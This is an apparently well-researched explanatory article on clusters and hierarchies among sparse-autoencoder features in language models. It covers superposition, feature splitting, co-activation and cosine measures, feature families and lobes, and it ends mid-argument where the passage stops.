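# Clusters and hierarchies among the features found by sparse autoencoders

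## Superposition, sparse autoencoders and what counts as a cluster or a hierarchy

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Each part is a direction in a high-dimensional space. A modest SAE has thousands of these directions, and the largest have millions. Related directions often lie near one another, and where a small SAE has one direction for a broad topic, a larger SAE often has several for narrower topics within it. Researchers call these patterns clusters and hierarchies, but they disagree about what produces them. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing the standard account of how networks store information, because that account gives no reason to expect clusters.

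### Activation vectors and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At any given layer, the model's state for a token is a list of numbers, typically several hundred to several thousand, called the activation vector. One can picture this vector as an arrow from the origin in a space with one dimension per number.

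A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why a tighter definition is hard to find. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then so does an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car". If only properties that humans can understand count, the definition leaves out whatever people have not yet noticed. The paper tentatively defines features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

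Most work on SAEs assumes that each feature has its own direction in activation space and that the features present on an input simply add up:

$$a = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_N w_N$$

Here $a$ is the activation vector, $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, given as a vector of length 1, and $f_i$ is the feature's strength, which is zero when the feature is absent. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known support comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

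We can read feature $i$ from $a$ by taking the inner product $w_i \cdot a$, which measures how far the activation extends along $w_i$. If all the directions are at right angles to each other, this product equals $f_i$.

### Superposition

A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles. Networks appear to represent many more features than that, and superposition is the name for this state of affairs. Some directions must then overlap, and the readout picks up an extra term:

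$$w_i \cdot a = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j$$

The sum on the right is interference. Overlap alone does not make a useful code, so Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define superposition by two conditions: every feature in the set overlaps with at least one other, and a single decoder can recover each feature's value to within a stated tolerance. The definition uses directions rather than neurons because a neuron that responds to unrelated features does not by itself prove superposition. For example, if two features lie on perpendicular axes, one for each neuron, and both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron then responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost.

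A small case, which Shi and colleagues also use, shows how a network can get away with overlap. Put three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

Any two of these directions have an inner product of −0.5. Suppose only feature 1 is present, with strength 1. The activation is $(1, 0)$ and the readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two should be zero, because features 2 and 3 are absent. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, changes the readouts to the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. It also gives the correct readouts for any other strength of feature 1.

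The readouts are wrong when features are active together. If features 1 and 2 both have strength 1, the readouts after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both appear at half their true strength. If all three features are active at equal strength, their arrows cancel and the activation is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

How much this matters depends on sparsity, meaning how rarely each feature occurs. If each of the three features is independently present on half of all inputs, two or more coincide on half of all inputs, and the scheme does not work. If each is present on 1 input in 100, two or more coincide on about 3 inputs in 10,000, or about 1% of the inputs that contain any feature at all. Errors that rare may well hurt a network's performance less than representing a third feature helps it.

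In the triangle, all interference is negative, so a ReLU removes it. Five features arranged as a pentagon in a plane also have positive interference. Each feature has two neighbours 72 degrees away, with a cosine of 0.31, and two more at 144 degrees, with a cosine of −0.81. When one feature is present at strength 1, its nearest neighbours have readouts of 0.31, which a ReLU leaves unchanged. The network can remove this interference with a negative bias, which subtracts a constant from every readout before the ReLU, and longer direction vectors to compensate. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, a feature at strength 1 has a readout of 1 and the other four have readouts of 0. However, the bias also suppresses faint features. A feature at strength 0.5 has a readout of only 0.28, and one below about 0.31 has a readout of 0.

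### What training does with independent features

Elhage and colleagues did not choose such arrangements by hand. They trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of feature values $f$ into fewer dimensions and rebuild it:

$$\hat{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions and $b$ is the bias. In the synthetic training data, each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The training loss was the squared error weighted by each feature's importance. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended on sparsity. When the features were never zero, it represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs,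 with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions.

The loss function explains why the shapes are regular. On inputs with a single active feature, it splits into a benefit from representing each feature and a penalty for every overlap that stays positive after the bias. Negative overlaps add no penalty. For equally important features, training then resembles the Thomson problem of finding how electric charges that repel one another settle on a sphere. In a larger run with 400 identical features and 30 dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees), with separate shapes at right angles to each other.

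Nothing in this setting pulls two directions together. Nearness increases the loss, so training spreads the directions as far apart as the space allows. Shi and colleagues give the classical result that, for $N$ directions of length 1 in $n$ dimensions, the squared overlaps summed over all ordered pairs must be at least $N(N-n)/n$. For the triangle ($N=3$, $n=2$), that minimum is 1.5, and its six ordered pairs, at 0.25 each, meet it exactly.

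Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that if superposition fully explained the geometry, the placement of each direction would carry no information beyond the correlations between features. Any nearly perpendicular arrangement would then work equally well, and a two-dimensional map of the directions would look like noise. Maps of real SAE dictionaries instead show neighbourhoods of related meanings. The argument has force, but it relies on a very idealised model. Elhage and colleagues suspected that their polytopes were partly an artefact of the set-up, and their toy networks behaved differently once features were correlated.

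### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows the features of a trained language model in advance, unlike those of a toy model, which the experimenter chooses. Researchers use SAEs to try to estimate the features' directions from activation vectors alone. Most later work builds on the design in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues. They collected 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons in its middle layer, and used them to train SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions.

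An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $a$ into a long list of non-negative numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder uses those numbers to rebuild the activation:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{a} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i$$

The vectors $b$ and $c$ are learned offsets. Each of the $m$ units is called a latent, and $m$ is the dictionary size. Latent $i$ has an activation $z_i$ and a decoder direction $d_i$, which is the vector it adds to the reconstruction when it is active.

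This encoder is deliberately weak. Stronger, iterative methods exist for finding sparse combinations, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover features that the language model cannot use. One linear map followed by a ReLU is close to what a layer of the model can compute.

Training minimises the reconstruction error under some pressure towards sparsity. Ideally one would penalise L0, the number of latents active on an input, but optimising a count directly is computationally intractable. The original remedy is the L1 penalty, which charges for the sum of the activations:

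$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The decoder directions must have length 1, or the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking its latent activations and lengthening its directions to compensate. Even with this constraint, the penalty makes latent activations too low. Suppose an input activation extends a distance $t$ along one latent's direction and no other latent is involved. If the latent's activation is $z$, the loss is $(t - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = t - \lambda/2$. When the latent is active, its activation is therefore $\lambda/2$ below the true value $t$. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that activation strengths from L1-trained SAEs are systematically too low for this reason.

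TopK avoids the problem by dropping the penalty and training on reconstruction error alone. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the encoder keeps the $k$ largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher sets L0 directly by choosing $k$. However, a latent that never makes the top $k$ receives no training signal and stays inactive. According to Shi and colleagues, up to 90% of latents died this way in very wide dictionaries, until an extra loss term that trains dead latents on the remaining reconstruction error cut the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents. Two common variants let the number of active latents vary between inputs. BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

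Researchers choose an SAE's dictionary size and sparsity level before training, so its latents are distinct from the language model's features, if the model has features at all. Much of the literature calls both "features", which assumes that latents correspond to features of the model when SAEs are meant to help settle that question. Shi and colleagues distinguish the two terms and point out that training 30 million latents would not establish that a model has 30 million features. Accurate reconstruction would not establish it either, because different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, and they took no side.

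### Three senses of structure

Researchers who report clusters or hierarchies among latents may have measured any of three things, and the words alone rarely reveal which.

One is closeness of decoder directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, two directions picked at random typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.3, unremarkable in a plane, is large. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) compares the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between any two latents in a dictionary with a level that high-dimensional geometry should permit, $\sqrt{20 \ln m / n}$, which is about 0.51 for 24,576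 latents in 768 dimensions. Publicly released SAEs often exceeded this level. That shows that SAE training fails to spread directions as widely as the space allows, but it is poor evidence of clustering, because a dictionary of that size has some 300 million pairs and a single very close pair is enough to exceed the level.

Co-activation is a separate matter. Two latents co-activate when both are active on the same input, and the result depends on what counts as one input. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, counted over blocks of 256 tokens, in 50,000 documents that they ran through Google's Gemma-2-2b model. On that count, a latent for opening brackets and a latent for code comments can co-activate constantly without ever firing on the same token. From such counts one can compute the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

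$$\phi = \frac{m_{11} m_{00} - m_{10} m_{01}}{\sqrt{(m_{11}+m_{10})(m_{01}+m_{00})(m_{11}+m_{01})(m_{10}+m_{00})}}$$

Here $m_{11}$ is the number of inputs on which both latents are active, $m_{10}$ is the number on which only the first is active, $m_{01}$ is the number on which only the second is active, and $m_{00}$ is the number on which neither is active. Phi is 0 when the latents fire independently and 1 when they fire on exactly the same inputs.

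Implication is what people usually have in mind when they speak of a hierarchy. If "dog" is a child of "animal", then whenever the dog latent is active the animal latent should be active too. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, measure this as a conditional probability:

$$P(\text{parent active} \mid \text{child active}) = \frac{m_{11}}{m_{11} + m_{01}}$$

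with $m_{01}$ now counting the inputs on which the child is active alone. Cosine and phi treat the two latents alike. Conditional activation does not, and that gives a hierarchy its up and down.

Some invented counts show how differently the measures behave. Take 10,000 tokens, on which the dog latent is active 200 times.

| Latents A and B | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither | Phi | P(A given B) | P(B given A) |
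|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal, dog | 190 | 810 | 10 | 8,990 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| cat, dog | 10 | 190 | 190 | 9,610 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| almost always on, dog | 190 | 9,310 | 10 | 490 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

For animal and dog, the numerator of phi is 190 × 8,990 − 810 × 10, or about 1,700,000. The denominator is the square root of 1,000 × 9,000 × 200 × 9,800, or 4,200,000. Phi is therefore 0.40, a moderate value for a nearly perfect parent and child. Because the animal latent fires five times as often as the dog latent, phi could be at most 0.43, even if every dog token were also an animal token. Grouping latents by phi thus tends to favour pairs of similar frequency over parents and their children.

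The bottom row has the opposite fault. A latent that is active on 95% of tokens, whether or not dog is active, counts as "containing" dog because the conditional probability is 0.95, even though phi is zero. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found a similar case, a latent with no discernible meaning that was active on 20% of tokens and scored as a perfect parent of most of the narrower latents they could interpret. In another case, a latent for words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", scored as the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it fired very faintly on those words. They conclude that implication is necessary for a parent and child but not sufficient. One should at least compare the conditional probability with how often the parent fires overall (for animal and dog, 0.95 against 0.10).

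A shortfall is also hard to interpret. The 10 tokens on which dog fires without animal may mean that the two are not really nested, or they may result from absorption, in which the child latent also represents the parent concept on those inputs and the parent latent does not fire. Grandien and colleagues therefore treat implication as only one of seven requirements for a meaningful hierarchy. Another is that when a parent is active, at least one of its children should often be active too. They also let a concept have several parents, so the hierarchy need not be a tree.

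### Co-activation without closeness

Latents that fire together can have different directions. Suppose activations always lie along the diagonal of a plane, $a = (t, t)$ with $t$ positive. Two latents with directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, each active at strength $t$, reconstruct every activation perfectly. They are always active together, but their cosine similarity is 0. Latents can also have the same direction, and so a cosine similarity of 1, but never co-activate if one fires on half of the inputs and the other on the remaining half. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that neither co-activation nor cosine similarity constrains the other, even when reconstruction is exact.

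Sparsity pressure works against the first of these arrangements. A single latent along the diagonal would do the same job with one active unit instead of two, and its L1 penalty would be about $1.41t$ instead of $2t$. We should therefore not expect perpendicular latents that are always active together. They can still be active together often, and *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (2025) reports a clear example from image embeddings. Its method learns a dictionary in which each group of directions represents one labelled concept. When the researchers decomposed new images without using the labels, directions from the same group tended to be active together, though they were nearly perpendicular to each other. The paper's explanation is that directions used together on the same images capture more of the variety within a concept if they do not duplicate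 one another. Because the grouping was built into the dictionary, the result shows that this can happen but is only weak evidence of what ordinary SAEs do.

In the language-model SAE that Li and colleagues studied, by contrast, latents that fired in the same passages also tended to have similar decoder directions. The definitions do not require the two kinds of structure to agree, so their agreement needs an explanation.

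### The question in dispute

The model may have learned to place related features near each other because later layers can use that arrangement. If so, a map of the latents shows roughly how the model organises what it has learned.

The clusters among SAE features might come from the data. Apollo Research offers a thought experiment about a space in which the distance between any two sentences matches the difference in their meaning. A sentence about a blue boat would sit near sentences about other boats and also near sentences about other blue things. The space would be full of clusters, and an SAE would find them to the extent that it works like a clustering method. These clusters would reflect what people write about, regardless of how the model computes with it.

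Some of the closeness between latents in a real dictionary could instead be an effect of the autoencoder's L0, a setting the researcher chooses. In toy experiments with known features, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that an SAE whose L0 is too high or too low learns latents that blend several correlated features. Latents that blend the same features should have higher cosine similarity with each other, and the paper proposes using the average absolute cosine similarity between latents to check whether L0 is right.

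The structure could come from the model, the data and the autoencoder together, since a model learns from data and an SAE can exaggerate a pattern that is really there. But these explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen to the clusters if one retrained the SAE, replaced the model with an untrained one, or intervened on a whole group of latents and observed the output. Li and colleagues measured the structure at several scales and acknowledged that they had not explained why it forms. Researchers disagree about how much each source contributes.

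## The view that clusters map the model's own concepts

The simplest explanation of the clusters is that two latents are close because the language model treats their concepts as related. Text about Alcatraz and text about the Golden Gate Bridge tend to continue in similar ways, so the model gives the two concepts similar directions, and its later layers can then process them similarly. An SAE trained on the model's activations recovers this arrangement, and a larger SAE recovers it in more detail. If this is right, a smaller dictionary leaves out some concepts but arranges the rest in the same way as a larger one.

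The researchers who supply the evidence are usually more cautious than this. Bricken and colleagues gave the fullest version of the view, as a conjecture to explain a pattern they had not expected.

### The first reports of feature splitting

"Towards Monosemanticity" compared dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents trained on the same neurons of a one-layer model. Because those neurons act directly on the model's next-token prediction, the paper could measure each latent's effect on that prediction as well as when the latent fires.

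In the smallest dictionary, one latent fired mainly on the word "the" in mathematical prose and raised the probability of words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". The largest of the three dictionaries had narrower latents in its place. One for machine learning promoted "dataset" and "classifier", one for abstract algebra and topology promoted "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory promoted "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". Bricken and colleagues called it feature splitting when several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one latent in a smaller SAE.

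To trace the splits, they compared when latents from different dictionaries fired. For each pair, they computed the cosine similarity of the activations twice, once on the tokens where the first latent was active and once on the tokens where the second was. They linked the pair if the larger value exceeded about 0.4. The links did not form a tree, because latents at one level could both split and merge to form those at the next. The decoder directions broadly agreed with the links, since latents for the same kind of text also had small angles between them.

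The most surprising case involved base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The 512-latent dictionary had one latent for base64 strings, the 4,096-latent dictionary had three, and the 16,384-latent dictionary had many more. Of the three, one responded more to letters and another to digits. The digit latent gave a much lower probability to a further digit, because two adjacent digits normally form a single token and so a one-digit token is rarely followed by another digit. The third latent had no obvious rule until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text, a distinction they had not been looking for.

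These cases are good evidence for the view because SAE training uses only the activations. It doesn't reward a latent for having a sensible effect on the model's predictions, yet the narrower latents had narrower and appropriate effects. However, the average of the model's activations on "the" in machine learning papers would probably also favour "dataset", since the model predicts that word in those contexts. A sensible effect therefore shows that a direction carries information the model uses, but not that the model has a separate unit for machine learning with the same boundaries as the dictionary's latent.

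Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would find. In their picture, many of these features form groups of similar features that the model packs close together, and a dictionary with too few latents covers the same features with less specific latents. The "correct" number of latents would then matter less than it seems, and a small dictionary could summarise a large model.

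The conjecture also explains why small dictionaries contain latents that fire on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. These latents are odd because a model can learn which tokens follow "P" without dedicating neurons to it. In larger dictionaries, the researchers found many "P" latents, each of which fires in a different context and affects the prediction differently. The small dictionary had apparently combined these into one latent.

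But why would a model pack similar features close together, when closeness causes interference? The answer Bricken and colleagues give is that similar features call for similar outputs. Suppose a model has two features for full stops in different kinds of text. Both should make the next token likely to begin with a space and a capital letter. A minimal way to write this down gives the two features a shared part $s$ and private parts $u_1$ and $u_2$, all of length 1 and perpendicular to one another:

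$$w_1 = \sqrt{\sigma}\, s + \sqrt{1-\sigma}\, u_1, \qquad w_2 = \sqrt{\sigma}\, s + \sqrt{1-\sigma}\, u_2$$

The cosine similarity of $w_1$ and $w_2$ is $\sigma$, the share of each squared length that lies along $s$. If that share is one half, the readout for the second feature is 0.5 whenever the first is present at strength 1. In the toy models of superposition, this would be an error. Here, half-activating the wrong full-stop feature still pushes the prediction towards a space and a capital, which is correct, so the interference does less harm. The toy models did not include shared outputs, and Bricken and colleagues concluded that the theory of superposition was missing something important.

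### The Golden Gate Bridge neighbourhood

A one-layer model learns very little, so it was unclear whether the pattern would hold in a large one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The activations came from the residual stream, the running state that each layer reads and adds to. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, although 65% of the latents in the largest never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

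One latent in the largest dictionary fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages. The researchers ranked other latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions to its own. The nearest included latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Latents for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County, elsewhere in northern or central California, were further away. Latents for tourist destinations with no connection to California, such as the Isle of Skye in Scotland and the Médoc wine region in France, were further still. *Scaling Monosemanticity* summarizes the pattern as "distance in decoder space maps roughly onto relatedness in concept space".

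*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that the choice of decoder directions matters because encoder directions would be a poor guide to which latents are related. An encoder direction determines when its latent activates. It must be roughly perpendicular to typical activations to keep the latent inactive on most inputs, whatever the latent means. The decoder direction, by contrast, is what the latent writes into the model's state.

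Splitting appeared at this scale too. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco in this neighbourhood, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. On the map view, these latents show one region in increasing detail, although Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, interpret the cluster as mixtures that share a component. The larger dictionaries also had a group of latents about earthquakes, while the smallest had nothing related nearby. A larger dictionary therefore adds latents for new topics as well as splitting existing ones.

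Two other neighbourhoods suggest that the arrangement extends beyond geography. Around a latent for immunology, one group of latents concerned weakened immune systems. Latents for specific diseases, then immune responses, then organ systems lay in one direction from that group, and latents for antibodies and vaccines lay in another. Latents for legal and social "immunity" formed a group well apart from the medical ones. The latents around one for inner conflict formed no clean groups, but those about balancing trade-offs lay near those about opposing principles and relatively far from those about reluctance and guilt.

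Whether a concept gets a latent depends heavily on how common it is. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept if the concept's frequency in the training data was at least roughly one over the number of latents that ever fire. By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion such latents before it is likely to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. A dictionary can therefore lack latents for concepts the model has learned. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

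This regularity fits the idea that larger SAEs map concepts in finer detail, but it does not show whether those concepts are the model's own or a product of the SAE's training. The SAEs and the model learned from similar mixtures of text, and Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's frequency mattered because of the model's training or the SAE's. They also described only three neighbourhoods in detail, each around a latent they found interesting, which is too small a sample to show how well distance reflects similarity in meaning across millions of latents.

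### The trouble with two-dimensional maps

Much of the intuition that SAE dictionaries fall into clusters comes from two-dimensional maps of their features. Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues published maps made with UMAP, and Li and colleagues used t-SNE. Both methods place high-dimensional points on a plane so that neighbours stay near each other. The results often show well-separated groups, but the gaps between them are not reliable evidence of clusters.

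Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that the strength of clustering in a dataset cannot be inferred from its t-SNE plot. Their proof relies on the fact that t-SNE gives the same output if one multiplies all the squared distances between points by a constant, or adds a constant to all of them. SAE dictionaries are a natural place for this to cause trouble. For decoder directions of length 1, the squared distance between two latents is

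$$\|d_i - d_j\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Dividing every cosine similarity in the dictionary by 100 changes each squared distance to one hundredth of its old value plus 1.98. Neither the scaling nor the added constant affects t-SNE's output, so a dictionary whose clusters have internal cosines of 0.6 can produce the same picture as one whose clusters have internal cosines of 0.006, though the second may need a space with more dimensions. The directions in the second dictionary are nearly orthogonal, and few people would say that it has clusters.

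Most pairs of latents in a real dictionary are nearly perpendicular, so most squared distances between latents are close to 2. Bergam and colleagues found that t-SNE is especially unstable when distances are nearly equal. When they changed the distances among 200 equidistant points by about 1%, in carefully chosen ways, they got strikingly different plots. UMAP was also very unstable near equal distances, although, unlike t-SNE, it is not exactly invariant to adding a constant to all squared distances.

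However, each latent has the same nearest neighbours in both dictionaries in the example. A list of nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, like the one around the Golden Gate Bridge latent, does not depend on the plot. The criticism applies to the claim that a dictionary divides into distinct groups, which needs a measurement in the original space.

### Feature families

If a model has concepts at several levels of generality, one might expect a single dictionary to contain both broad and narrow ones. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for groups of related broad and narrow features, which they called feature families. A family consists of a frequent parent latent and several rarer children within one dictionary, unlike splitting, which relates dictionaries of different sizes.

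They used embeddings, single vectors that each summarise a whole text. They ran the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine learning papers through an OpenAI embedding model, and trained separate TopK SAEs on the two collections, with dictionaries of 3,072 to 9,216 latents. Each input represented a whole abstract, so two latents co-activated if both were active on the same abstract.

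The method first discards latents that are hard to interpret. One language model writes a label for each latent, a second uses the label to predict which new abstracts will activate it, and the method keeps only the latents whose activations the second model predicts accurately. For each pair of remaining latents, it computes the probability that one is active given that the other is, and drops values below 0.1. It then builds a maximum spanning tree, which links the latents through their strongest connections without loops, and points each link from the more frequent latent to the rarer one. Each latent with no incoming link is the head of a family.

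Suppose a latent for galaxies is active on 1,000 abstracts, one for spiral galaxies on 100 and one for dwarf galaxies on 80. The spiral and galaxy latents are both active on 95 abstracts, the dwarf and galaxy latents on 75, and the spiral and dwarf latents on 4. Dividing each overlap by the number of abstracts on which the rarer latent is active gives 0.95, 0.94 and 0.05. Only the last is below the threshold, so the tree links both narrow latents to the galaxy latent but not to each other. The researchers then removed the parents and repeated the procedure, for three rounds in all, to find smaller families inside larger ones.

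Families typically had five to seven members, and between 23% and 41% of latents belonged to a family that an automated labeller could describe well. In astrophysics, child latents activated with their parent about 7 to 12 times as often as with one another. O'Neill and colleagues take this as a sign of hierarchy, in which, for example, a spiral galaxy is always a galaxy but seldom a dwarf galaxy.

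In machine learning the ratio was much lower, between 1.2 and 3.5, and even a value above 1 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the method defines the parent as the more frequent latent. If three latents fired independently, the two rarer ones would still coincide with the most frequent one more often than with each other. For the same reason, the direction of each link is no evidence that the broader concept contains the narrower one. Latents also co-activated 1.8 to 8.4 times as strongly within families as outside them, but grouping latents by co-activation tends to produce that result. The best evidence for the families is that many of them make sense to someone reading the labels.

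Families also fit awkwardly with the part of the conjecture about idealised features that says narrow features are the true ones and broad latents are only blurred versions of them. If that were right, a parent should disappear once its children have latents of their own, but some parents in these dictionaries persist beside their children. A supporter of the map view can reply that the model represents both galaxies in general and particular kinds of galaxy, and that one dictionary can hold latents for both.

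### Lobes in Gemma

Li and colleagues found a link between co-activation and decoder direction using statistical tests rather than inspected examples. They compared this link to the layout of brains, where neurons with related functions tend to sit together, and called a group of latents that fire together a lobe.

They used a public SAE trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, with about 16,000 latents, of which an average of 41 were active per token. They counted a latent as active in a 256-token block if its activation exceeded 1 on any token in the block, and computed the phi coefficient for every pair of latents. They then grouped the latents by spectral clustering, which treats them as a network with stronger links between pairs that co-activate more, and divides the network so that most strong links stay inside a group. This step did not use decoder directions.

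With two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue, such as chat rooms and parliamentary proceedings, and one for long scientific papers. The researchers also tried four measures of co-activation other than phi, and the lobe for code and mathematics appeared with each.

For their first test, they clustered the same latents again by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They measured how well these clusters matched the lobes using adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 when two clusterings agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they are identical. For a chance baseline, they shuffled the labels of the cosine-based clusters. The real agreement was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled results.

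In the second test, they trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder direction. They fitted it on 80% of the latents and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the classifier again with random vectors of length 1 in place of the decoder directions. The classifier did better with the real directions by 74 standard deviations.

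Both tests reject the hypothesis that latents which fire together are scattered uniformly through activation space. Any consistent relation between co-activation and direction would produce the same result, whatever its cause. For example, if code passages produced activations in one region of the space, latents that fire on code would point towards that region, and both tests would detect it. The comparison with random vectors therefore cannot distinguish a model that organises its concepts from an SAE that reproduces a division in the text.

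The tests leave almost no doubt that the relation exists, but a result 954 standard deviations from chance can still come from a fairly weak relation. The standard deviation here measures how much the shuffled results vary, and with 16,000 latents they hardly vary at all. If two ways of dividing 16,384 latents into equal halves agree on about 64% of the latents, where chance would give 50%, the adjusted mutual information is only about 0.06, but the result is already about 950 standard deviations from chance.

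The lobes are also far larger than the neighbourhoods that first suggested the map view. Dividing a dictionary into code and prose does little to show whether Alcatraz should lie near the Golden Gate Bridge. Li and colleagues made one comparison at the smaller scale, and found that latents had higher phi coefficients with their nearest neighbours by cosine similarity than with randomly chosen partners. The effect was weaker at layer 0, the start of the model, than at layer 12. We would expect this if the model builds up the arrangement as it processes text, but many early latents respond to single tokens, and that alone might make them follow the topic of a passage less closely.

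### Parallelograms and the overall shape

If directions form a map of the model's concepts, the same step on the map might always mean the same thing. The word vectors for "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", for instance, would then form a parallelogram. Li and colleagues searched for parallelograms and trapezoids, which they called crystals. Four vectors $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ form a parallelogram if $b - a \approx d - c$, and a trapezoid if the two differences have the same direction, even if their lengths differ. One candidate trapezoid was Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern, where the step goes from a country to its capital. They clustered the differences between pairs of vectors so that each cluster would correspond to one relation.

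This search found mostly noise among the decoder directions of SAE latents. To find out why, the researchers examined the model's own activations for pairs of words with known relations. Most candidates there were also far from being parallelograms or trapezoids. At layer 0, the largest source of variation among the differences between paired words' activations was word length, which has nothing to do with meaning. For example, "Switzerland" is much longer than "Bern", and this distorts the shape.

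They removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, which takes word pairs grouped by known relation and finds a projection where the differences between groups are large compared with the variation within them. Afterward, pairs with the same relation formed tighter clusters, and the parallelograms and trapezoids became much clearer. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, since the method uses the known relations to choose the projection. More importantly, the improvement was in the model's activations. It suggests that word length and similar factors might also hide parallelograms among latents, but Li and colleagues did not show that latents form them. The direct evidence from SAE dictionaries on whether they do goes against the map view.

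Li and colleagues also tested the whole set of decoder directions against the null hypothesis that they come from a Gaussian cloud with the same spread in every direction. Instead, the variance fell off roughly as a power law from the widest direction to narrower ones. The fall was steepest in the middle of the model, with a slope of −0.47 at layer 12 against about −0.25 at layers 0 and 24. It was also steeper for decoder directions than for the model's activations. They speculate that middle layers compress information into fewer dimensions. A cloud can be stretched without containing clusters, so they also estimated how far its entropy fell below that of a Gaussian with the same covariance. They conclude that the directions are strongly clustered, especially in the middle layers. But they define the measure so that higher values mean more clustering, then describe its values in those layers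 as reduced, so the comparison between layers is hard to rely on.

These measurements are part of a wider effort to describe how models arrange concepts. Park and others, for example, report that hierarchically related concepts have perpendicular representations. The patterns that Li and colleagues found among latents could all exist even if the model did not use the arrangement. The strongest reason to think that the arrangement matters is a more general argument.

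### The argument from feature placement

Apollo Research's post on feature geometry proposes testing whether someone understands an activation space by whether they can describe it, in terms they understand, well enough for another person to build a space that works equally well. Suppose an SAE had no reconstruction error and an accurate description in words for every latent. Someone relying on superposition alone could list the features and say which are present on each input, but the most they could add about the directions is a table of correlations between features.

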